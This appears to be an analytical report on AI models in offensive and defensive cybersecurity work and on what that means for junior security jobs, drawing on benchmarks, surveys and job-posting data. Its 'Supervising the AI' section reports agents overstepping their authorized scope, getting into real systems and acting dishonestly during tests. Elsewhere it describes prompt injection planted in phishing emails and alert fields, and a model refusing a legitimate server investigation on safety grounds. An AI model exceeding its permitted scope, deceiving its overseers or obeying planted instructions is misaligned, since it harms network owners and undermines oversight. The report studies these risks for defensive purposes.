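The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its practice networks before. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that no model had completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer.

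The conditions favored the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and there were no active defenders. A SOC would have 15 hours to notice an intruder who needed that long, and the NCSC has described recent AI-assisted attacks as noisy. The test therefore shows that these models can find a way through a well-built network that nobody is watching, but not whether they could have got past an alert team or defended the network themselves.

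Even so, it weakens the case that technical skill will keep people in work. Companies pay experienced penetration testers to find attack paths through hardened networks, and $168 wouldn't buy much of a tester's time. A testing firm also has to agree on the limits of a test, avoid breaking the client's systems and explain the results, but these tasks call for the other three kinds of judgment.

Defenders can use the same skill on their own systems. In a two-week sprint, AISI staff had a range of models look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of their research platform. They found and fixed several, including one in their cloud environment that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI's engineers and security staff ran the search, so the sprint doesn't show what the models would have achieved alone.

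### Tests of AI on defensive work

A model that attacks a network gets quick feedback, because the exploit either works or fails. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, David Chismon argues that defenders rarely get such a clear answer, and he cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones.

Several 2026 tests measured how well AI handles defensive work. In July, *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on copies of the disks of ten hacked cloud servers and the alerts from a security product. Each model had to work out what the attacker had done and write a cleanup plan. Between 60 and 70 percent of the attacker's actions had set off no alert, so a model that only followed up the alerts would miss most of the attacker's actions.

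The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 79.0 percent for detection and 65.7 percent for planning. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7 and 36.0 percent. No model dealt completely with any of the servers. The plans usually began correctly, for instance by stopping a malicious program, but left out later steps, such as replacing stolen passwords or checking that the business's own service still worked after the cleanup. Opus 4.7 also refused on safety grounds to investigate a server infected by a worm, and its average excludes that server.

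These scores are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues compare the models with one another and with a conventional scanner, so it isn't clear how far 79 percent is from what a good human responder would score. Three AI models, including Opus 4.7 itself, did the grading.

SecRespond required only a plan. Earlier, in January, *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) let four models act. Each worked through 40 simulated incidents in which an attacker stole a password by phishing and moved through the network while the model investigated. The model could isolate a computer, block a web domain or reset a user's account. The last column of the table is calculated from Barnes's percentages.

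| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with a wrong action | Share of the incidents in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% |

Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they usually acted against something harmless as well. Barnes concludes that they lack restraint, but credits Sonnet 4.5 with some because it investigated for longer and acted less often. That seems a little generous, since when Sonnet did act, it made a mistake about as often as DeepSeek.

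A third test covered alert triage, the work most associated with beginners. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a technology company with 200 staff and 26 types of attack. A language model that could close alerts by itself removed 90 percent of the false positives it saw. It also removed 31 to 44 percent of the real attacks it saw, so no analyst would have looked at them. Attackers could make this worse by writing an innocent explanation into a field the model read.

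The results improved when fixed rules determined in advance which alerts the model could close. About 80 percent of the attacks the system detected then went to analysts regardless of the model's assessment. The model decided on the remaining 25 attacks and wrongly closed none of them, though it wrongly closed four in a later set of simulations. The whole system still detected only 61 percent of attacks, and only 17 percent of attacks of types it hadn't been tuned for.

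Most of the models that did poorly on defense are older than the ones that broke into Zero Energy, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show that AI can attack but can't defend. Barnes tested models from around the end of 2025, and Canale used a lightweight Gemini model and Gemini 4 at a low-effort setting. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, a fairly recent model, failed Zero Energy completely. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 models on 25 simulated incidents and 135 alerts. It found that newer models did significantly better than older ones, especially on complex investigations, but still had a lot of room for improvement. Nobody seems to have published a comparable defensive test of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap between attack and defense may be partly due to the age of the models tested.

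### A hospital server at two in the morning

Better models might still lack knowledge of the organization. Suppose an AI agent in a hospital's security operations center detects a server contacting an address that a ransomware group has used, and recommends cutting the server's network connections. Waiting would give the ransomware time to spread if the server is infected, but disconnecting an uninfected server would shut down hospital equipment needlessly.

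*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) says the NCSC advises defenders to judge the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies these five factors to the hospital.

| Factor | What someone has to find out | Could better data access supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Which other systems use the server | Mostly, if the network records are complete |
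| Impact | What the wards lose when it goes offline | Partly, because the backup procedure may be on file but the night staff may never have practised it |
| Criticality | Whether a patient depends on it now | Partly, from the operating schedule |
| Predictability | Whether isolation will have side effects | Only if someone has tested it |
| Reversibility | How quickly staff can reconnect it | Partly, from records of past outages |

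An engineer who has worked at the hospital for years may know something that isn't in the records. For example, the inventory might list the server as an archive when it also sends blood test results to the emergency department, through a connection someone made in a hurry three years ago and never recorded. She would call the emergency department before disconnecting the server.

Much of this knowledge depends less on people than it seems to. An agent with access to the network traffic could see the blood results passing through the server, possibly before the engineer learned of them. It could also message the ward and ask.

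Models don't always use the data they can access, though. Barnes's four models could look up reliable evidence about a computer or account before acting against it, but even the most careful did so for only 54 percent of its actions. A supervisor would soon correct a junior analyst who isolated servers without checking what they were. Training may teach models to check first too, so this weakness could be temporary.

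The data are also worse in practice than in most tests. Canale's simulated company logged everything and had complete tables linking people, devices and services, so Canale describes its positive results as best cases. When Canale ran the same detection methods on a real log of user logins, without such tables, the methods found a red team's activity only once within the limit of ten false positives a day. Few hospitals have records as tidy as the simulation's. Until they do, people who know where the records are wrong or who correct them will be useful.

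### Who answers for the decision

Even with complete data, a hospital would still have to judge how many minutes without blood results to accept in return for a lower chance of a ransomware attack. Doctors, managers and security staff may reasonably disagree, and someone has to make the decision and take the blame if it turns out to be wrong.

Martin reports that Chismon thinks a human has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, because a faulty patch or firewall rule can do the same damage as an attack. Some board members would see little difference between the two, except that "the board can’t shout at an attacker over the phone."

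Security chiefs seem to think along similar lines. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a paper describing an AI agent for SOCs, reports that they consistently raise five concerns before they let such an agent act:

- what its false positives will cost
- whether they can undo its actions
- whether they can test an action safely before the agent carries it out
- whether its records will satisfy auditors
- when a human has to step in

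Only the last concern requires a person, and the paper's system requires human approval only for irreversible actions. The agent may take reversible steps after a second AI agent has checked the evidence. In a hospital, isolating a server might count as reversible because staff can reconnect it, even though harm to a patient while it is disconnected could be permanent.

Human approval also causes delays, which people who call it essential tend to leave out. The agent in *SENTINEL-RL* handles an incident in about six seconds, while a manager woken at two in the morning may need twenty minutes. If ransomware can spread across the hospital in ten minutes, the manager will respond too late to help. The hospital could avoid this delay by deciding in advance which servers the agent may isolate without asking. People would still use their judgment, but they would do so once, when they write the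 rule, instead of for every alert.

Unlike the other kinds of judgment, accountability will still be needed as models improve. But a person can be accountable without exercising any judgment. A manager who approves every recommendation within five seconds will be blamed for the bad ones without having prevented any of them. Accountability therefore ensures that a named person is responsible for each decision, but the same person can be responsible for a great many.

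The NCSC doesn't seem to expect that humans will always need to approve each action. It is building a national defense capability, Cyber Shield, and Computer Weekly reports that the agency imagines AI agents finding weaknesses and defending against them "without necessarily needing human intervention." For now, Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarizing reports on new threats for analysts.

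### Supervising the AI

In 2026, AI agents went beyond what their testers had authorized in several cybersecurity tests. Martin reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into real systems during security tests that summer. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the conduct of its Claude Mythos 5 model in one such test "a severe form of dishonesty."

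If an agent may be dishonest, a supervisor can't rely on the agent's report of what it did and needs separate records that the agent can't edit. Checking those records takes skill. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15 hours to break into Zero Energy, and a reviewer would have to recognize the one step in all that activity that went outside the permitted network.

Some supervision, however, doesn't require anyone to watch. In most of the summer's cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login credentials. A test network with no route to the internet, or with no real credentials on it, would probably have prevented many of these cases. Someone has to set up these limits properly, but they don't then need the constant attention that reading logs does.

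Defenders have another reason to supervise their tools, which is that attackers can manipulate them. A defensive agent has to read phishing emails and logs that attackers can write to, and these may contain hidden instructions for the agent, a technique known as prompt injection. In OpenSec, crude instructions rarely worked, but ones that fit the context of the incident influenced the models in 15 to 25 percent of cases. Phishing emails can also fool human analysts, but an attacker who finds wording that fools a model can use it against every company that runs that model.

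Supervision may get easier as models improve. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. But Astra is also much better at breaking into networks, so it may do more damage when it does overstep, and total harm could still rise even if incidents become rarer.

### Whose judgment it is

The forum consensus is therefore roughly right about accountability and supervision, and right for now about knowledge of the organization. But it does little to reassure beginners, because employers can accept it and still stop hiring juniors if only senior people have the judgment they need.

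Canale's system leaves every decision to analysts but sends them only about six false positives a day, plus the attacks it detects. At 45 minutes each, the false positives would take one person less than four and a half hours a day. The company would still need human judgment, but a single experienced analyst could supply most of it.

When Canale made the simulated company ten times as large, analysts who could still handle only the same number of false positives a day found half the share of attacks. The company would have to hire more analysts or accept missing more attacks. It might not hire beginners, because the rules send the riskiest alerts straight to a person, and most employers would want that person to have some experience.

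Knowledge of the organization is the most promising kind of judgment for juniors, because it depends more on time spent in one place than on years in the profession. A technician who has worked at the hospital for two years may know more about its blood-test server than a consultant with twenty years' experience elsewhere. Juniors could keep the inventory accurate, find out what the wards actually use, and give the AI agent the information it lacks. But the hospital might give this work to its ordinary IT staff, and the agent will need less human help as its information improves.

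Accountability and supervision offer beginners less. A hospital won't ask a new graduate to answer for shutting down the emergency department's computers, and someone who has never investigated an intrusion will struggle to tell when an AI agent has misread one. People acquire this judgment by making small decisions on the job, but *SENTINEL-RL* assigns reversible decisions to the agent and irreversible ones to humans. Although this is a sensible way to limit damage, the reversible decisions are the ones a beginner could safely get wrong. An employer could reserve some of them for juniors and have the agent check their answers, though this would slow the response.

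## What surveys and hiring figures show about junior security jobs

If triage fills 70 percent of a junior analyst's week and AI takes over 80 percent of the triage, 44 percent of the analyst's work remains. That includes the 30 percent of the week spent on other tasks and the 14 percent spent on triage that AI doesn't handle. A team of ten juniors would then have enough work for four or five. To keep all ten, the total workload would have to grow to about 2.3 times its old size (1 ÷ 0.44).

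The 70 and 80 percent are only illustrative, and the answer changes a good deal with them.

| Share of the week spent on triage | Share of triage that AI takes over | Work that remains | Workload needed to keep every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 44% | 2.3 times the old one |
| 70% | 95% | 33.5% | 3.0 times |
| 70% | 50% | 65% | 1.5 times |
| 40% | 80% | 68% | 1.5 times |

The table doesn't include time spent checking the AI's work. If checking took up a tenth of the week, 54 percent of the work in the top row would remain, and 1.9 times the old workload would be enough to fill the same working hours. In the university trial of the Companion, the three heaviest users seem to have saved 30 to 50 percent of their time. A SOC with similar savings would need 1.4 to 2 times its old workload.

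Workloads can grow that much, as curl's roughly twentyfold rise in security reports shows. But those reports went to experienced maintainers, and growth protects junior jobs only if employers give the extra work to juniors.

Hiring also reacts more sharply than employment. Suppose a SOC has ten juniors and each year replaces two who leave or are promoted. If AI reduces the number it needs to eight, it can cut the two jobs without layoffs by hiring nobody for a year. Its junior employment would fall by 20 percent that year, and its junior hiring by 100 percent. Layoff figures can therefore stay low even when graduates can't find jobs.

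No hiring figures yet show the effect of Anthropic's October 2026 programs, because the newest security job data end in September and most of the surveys are older. At best, the data and surveys show what was already happening to junior jobs when the forum debate began.

### What SOC staff expect

Swimlane, which sells software for automating security operations, surveyed 500 people who work in the field, all at organizations that already use AI. According to Zorz, nearly half expected entry-level jobs to become harder to get. That figure combines two predictions, that employers will ask for more knowledge and experience and that beginners will have fewer chances to gain it. Only a small share expected traditional roles simply to shrink. The most common prediction was new jobs overseeing, checking and coordinating AI systems. One percent, or about five people, thought the analyst career path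 would stay as it is.

Jobs can become "harder to land" without becoming fewer. An employer might still hire ten analysts a year but now require two years' experience from each, which leaves as many jobs as before but none for graduates. The respondents were also making predictions. All of them already had jobs, and the sample did not include people who had looked for a first SOC job and failed.

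About a quarter of respondents said AI had made it harder for them to build security skills. Of these, 91 percent were happier in their work because of AI, compared with 92 percent of those who said it had helped them learn. A manager who asks only about satisfaction therefore won't notice the problem.

Swimlane benefits if managers believe that analysts enjoy automation, so the satisfaction figures are somewhat suspect. The sample may also be biased in the tools' favor, because it excludes organizations that tried AI and gave it up. Swimlane had less reason to exaggerate how many people's skills were declining.

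Three-quarters of the leaders in the survey said AI was extensively deployed across several security functions, compared with about half of the practitioners. If leaders overestimate what the tools already do, they may stop hiring juniors too early. Zorz cautions that the two groups came from different organizations, so the leaders may have been describing workplaces that use more AI.

### What employers have done so far

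In a May survey by ISC2 (2026) of professionals who use AI, 56 percent said AI had reduced the need for entry-level roles and 53 percent said it was creating new entry-level opportunities, so at least 9 percent must have said both. Both can be true, since a company might need fewer people to read alerts and more to test AI systems. Neither figure measures how many jobs were lost or created. Respondents were less divided about skills, with only 26 percent saying AI had reduced the need for foundational security skills and 62 percent saying it had not.

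In a SANS Institute survey of more than 900 security leaders and human resources staff, only 16 percent said AI had reduced headcount at their organizations, while 49 percent reported less time spent on manual analysis. SC Media's coverage suggests that cuts were more common than the 16 percent figure indicates. It reports that only 39 percent of organizations had seen no AI-related reductions in roles, which implies that about 61 percent had seen some.

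The two results are compatible because a "reduction" in this survey could be a hiring freeze or a merger of several roles into one. SOC and security analysts were affected most often, at 32 percent, followed by threat intelligence analysts at 26 percent and incident responders at 22 percent. SC Media writes that "most" of the reductions hit entry-level analysts, but 32 percent is the largest share rather than a majority. SANS says the 32 percent applies to organizations where roles had changed. If those are the 61 percent, about one organization in five had reduced its analyst roles in some way.

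Anthropic found a similar pattern outside security when it interviewed people at 58 of its US business customers. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated a position. Most of the reductions came from companies expecting to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from leaving a role empty after someone resigned.

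One of these companies cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent after an AI agent began checking documents against the company's approval rules. Another decided it could do without junior data analysts because its executives could now query its databases themselves. Neely points out that junior analysts learn what to question by writing such queries and defending the results.

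Customers of an AI company probably use AI more than most firms do, and a manager may prefer to attribute a hiring freeze to AI when it has more ordinary causes. The two-thirds figure is therefore likely too high for employers in general. The finding of many hiring cuts but almost no dismissals is more believable because the SANS survey also suggests this pattern.

### Security job postings in 2026

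US employers advertised fewer security jobs in 2026. The staffing firm CyberSN takes listings from a data provider, removes duplicates and sorts the rest by the work they describe. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) gives these totals for the first nine months of each year:

| Year | Postings, January to September | 2026 compared with that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 273,498 | 13.8% lower |
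| 2024 | 244,911 | 3.7% lower |
| 2025 | 320,210 | 26.4% lower |
| 2026 | 235,786 | – |

People can argue for a collapse by quoting the 26.4 percent figure, or against one by quoting the 3.7 percent figure. *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) sensibly gives both and notes that 2025 was an unusually strong year. If AI had been steadily reducing demand for security staff since ChatGPT appeared, postings should have fallen between 2024 and 2025, but they rose by 31 percent. AI could still explain part of the fall in 2026, when the models got much better at security work, but one bad year after a very good one isn't enough to show whether it did.

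CyberSeek, a database of US security jobs supported by the government's NICE education program, also recorded growth before 2026. NICE (2025) reported 514,359 listings over a 12-month period starting in 2024, 12 percent more than in the previous 12 months. CyberSN counted far fewer, 338,138 in 2024 and 392,356 in 2025, so the two sources evidently define a security job differently. CyberSeek's figures end before the 2026 decline, so they can't confirm it.

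CyberSN reports entry-level jobs separately. They made up 9.5 percent of all postings in 2026, or about 22,400 in nine months. The share was 7.3 percent in defense, the category that includes security analysts, and 24.1 percent in governance, risk and compliance, where people track an organization's risks and deal with auditors and regulators. Compliance had about a third as many postings as defense, but by these percentages it had more entry-level ones, roughly 8,400 compared with 7,100.

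Compliance grew from 9.4 percent of postings in 2023 to 14.8 percent in 2026, while defense fell from 47.1 to 41.5 percent. Zorz reports that much of the growth in compliance comes from jobs for privacy and cybersecurity attorneys, which a SOC applicant can't take without a law degree, so compliance isn't necessarily the better way in for a student. CyberSN's table also doesn't compare the entry-level shares with those of 2025, so it doesn't show whether beginners lost more than everyone else when postings fell.

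Postings for security analysts fell by 11.3 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, and postings for penetration testers fell by 26.6 percent. Over the first nine months of the year, tester postings were down by nearly half from 2025. If AI caused these declines, it reduced demand for some experienced specialists faster than for analysts, which the usual prediction about junior jobs doesn't explain. However, testers are a small group, and companies with tight budgets can postpone a test more easily than they can stop monitoring alerts.

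The gap between senior and junior postings is much wider in the G7 data from SiliconANGLE, which runs to March 2026. Senior postings grew by 65 percent and junior postings by 5.9 percent, after junior postings had shrunk slightly in the previous half-year. These figures are hard to reconcile with CyberSN's, because the United States belongs to the G7 and its postings were already below the previous year's level. The two sources may be counting different kinds of security job, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on either until someone explains the difference.

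Employment figures would be better evidence than postings, since one posting can lead to three hires or to none. But official US statistics count information security analysts as a single occupation, without separating junior analysts from senior ones. The closest worldwide figure is ISC2's estimate that the security workforce grew only 0.1 percent in 2024, to 5.5 million people, after growing 8.7 percent in 2023, according to ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic*. This slowdown came well before Claude Mythos.

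### Young workers in other exposed jobs

Economists have better data on young workers in general. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford published a study of payroll records, which show who is employed. According to Fortune (2025), they found that early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had a 13 percent relative decline in employment since companies began using the technology widely.

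"Relative" means that the economists compared these workers with others. If both groups had started at 100 jobs and the comparison group had grown to 110, a 13 percent relative decline would leave the exposed group at about 96. Most of that gap would be jobs that were never created, so very few people would have had to lose their jobs.

The 13 percent figure covers exposed jobs ranging from software development to customer service and isn't specific to security. Security analysts resemble the exposed workers in some respects, because they work at a screen, mostly with text and code. But AI also gives attackers new abilities, which increases the need for defenders, while it creates no similar need for customer service agents. The decline for young security staff could therefore be smaller, at least while attacks are rising.

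Anthropic's own economists found weaker signs of the same thing in a March 2026 study. According to City AM's *Anthropic*, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 14 percent since 2022. The researchers warned that this result was only marginally statistically significant, so it could be partly chance. They found no significant rise in unemployment among workers in those occupations.

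The results of such a study also depend on how researchers define exposure. Anthropic distinguishes between the tasks a language model could in theory perform and those people actually use Claude for. In computer and mathematical occupations, which include security analysts, a model could in theory perform 94 percent of tasks, but people use Claude for far fewer. A prediction based on the 94 percent figure would greatly overstate how much had changed.

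In July, Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory wrote that he didn't see a significant effect of AI on the US labor market (Fortune, 2026). Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June. Neither contradicts the Stanford result, since young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, and a graduate who takes a shop job because no SOC will hire her counts as employed.

### Junior hiring at Anthropic

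Three months later, McCrory and three co-authors published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which found that the company had been filling a smaller share of its technical positions with juniors as its use of AI agents grew. By August, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour a person worked.

Juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of new technical hires, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the full report at length. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21 percent in early 2025 to 14 percent.

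Even so, the number of juniors at Anthropic has probably gone up. The company tripled in size in a year, while technical staff went from 61 to 56 percent of the total. If it had grown from 1,000 to 3,000 people, its junior technical staff would have increased from about 128 to about 235, even though their share of technical staff fell by a third. But the junior share of new technical hires dropped from 27 to 9 percent, so Anthropic must have hired fewer juniors than before unless it at least tripled its technical hiring. The report says only that technical hiring kept growing.

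AI seems to be part of the reason. In an internal survey in April 2026, around a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers reported "hiring less due to AI." The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes co-founder Jack Clark, who told the magazine Reason that the company hires more people with a lot of experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before." Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and now Claude does much of that work.

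However, most of the managers did not report hiring less. People inside the company began to talk about needing fewer juniors only in January 2026, whereas the report measures the decline from early 2025. A company that is tripling in size may also want people who need little training, with or without AI. *Счёт 27:9 не в пользу людей* (Antipov, 2026) notes Anthropic's own warning that one company's experience can't be generalized to the whole labor market.

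According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article, outside researchers also questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, at a time when the company was expected to list on the stock market soon. A firm that sells AI agents has something to gain from telling investors how much work the agents do. But the company also admits in the report that none of its measures for staff directly address the slowdown in junior hiring, which would be an unusual admission in an advertisement.

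The report is at most an early warning for security jobs. Its figures cover all technical staff, not SOC analysts specifically, although managers did say that Claude increasingly writes code and looks for errors, and looking for errors is close to security work. Anthropic also has first access to its strongest models and plenty of engineers to build tools around them. A hospital or an insurer has neither, so any similar change there will probably be slower.

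### Budget cuts, interest rates and other explanations

Entry-level hiring in security was weak before AI could do much of the work. Saurabh (2026) cites a CyberSN estimate that postings for security analysts fell by roughly 25 percent between 2022 and 2024, and uses it in *The Bench You'll Need in Three Years* to argue that employers should keep hiring juniors. ASIS International reports that in a 2024 ISC2 survey, more than 30 percent of participants had no entry-level staff on their teams, and 15 percent had nobody with one to three years' experience.

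Budgets are the best-documented alternative explanation. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) reports a survey of 16,029 people from July and August 2025. Of those surveyed, 39 percent had seen a security hiring freeze at their organization over the previous year, 36 percent had seen budget cuts and 24 percent had seen layoffs. A third said their organization lacked the money to staff its security team adequately.

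Only 28 percent had AI tools in regular use by then. If all respondents were asked both questions, at least 11 percent worked somewhere with a hiring freeze and no AI tools in regular use. Those employers might have frozen hiring because they expected AI to take over the work later, but a lack of money is the simpler explanation.

Hiring freezes also became more common with size, from 28 percent at the smallest organizations to 49 percent at those with at least 10,000 staff. The largest organizations are the most likely to run a SOC with many tier-1 analysts, so a freeze there blocks many entry-level hires at once. However, budget cuts can't easily explain why 2026 was so much worse than 2025, because the share of respondents reporting them rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 37 percent in 2024 and then leveled off. Almost a third expected more cutbacks in the following year, but that doesn't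 show that the cutbacks happened.

Interest rates probably affect hiring through the same budgets. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5 percent in 2023, which made borrowing more expensive for companies and fundraising harder for startups. The investment firm SignalFire (2025) describes technology companies with tighter budgets hiring "leaner and later," and cites data showing that startups at an early funding stage were 20 percent smaller than in 2020. The timing fits the fall in analyst postings after 2022, but ChatGPT also appeared in late 2022, which makes the causes hard to separate. Early versions were poor at triage, though, so they are unlikely to account for most of a 25 percent drop by 2024.

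There is less evidence for offshoring. In ISC2's 2025 study, 20 percent of respondents said their organization outsourced work to make up for missing skills, and 19 percent said it brought in outside service providers. Neither answer shows whether the work went abroad. CyberSN found that contract jobs rose 2.2 percentage points to 12.1 percent of US defense postings in 2026, but contractors may work in the same office as the employees they replaced. Outsourcing can move junior jobs from one company's figures to another's, possibly in a country that CyberSN doesn't cover.

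Employers often say that the applicants are the problem. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Insights on Entry-Level Cyber Workforce Preparedness*, produced with the College Board, reports that employers have trouble finding candidates who combine technical knowledge with real-world experience and communication skills. It adds that 85 percent of security decision-makers consider most students unprepared for a security job straight out of high school, but that figure does not cover people with a degree.

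The Cisco-founded consortium behind the G7 data uses the term "experience paradox" for the demand for senior skills in jobs labeled entry-level. That demand could explain why senior postings grew so much faster than junior ones. A general shortage of money would probably hold back both, though a company with money for only one post might well choose an experienced person.

The demand for experience is also partly tied to AI. When Cisco asked security leaders what entry-level candidates lacked, the most common answer was hands-on experience with AI agents, at 49 percent, followed by technical depth in security, at 48 percent. Employers who automate triage may therefore be raising the requirements for the junior jobs that remain. Graduates can probably gain experience with AI agents more easily than technical depth, because they can practice with an ordinary subscription before being hired.
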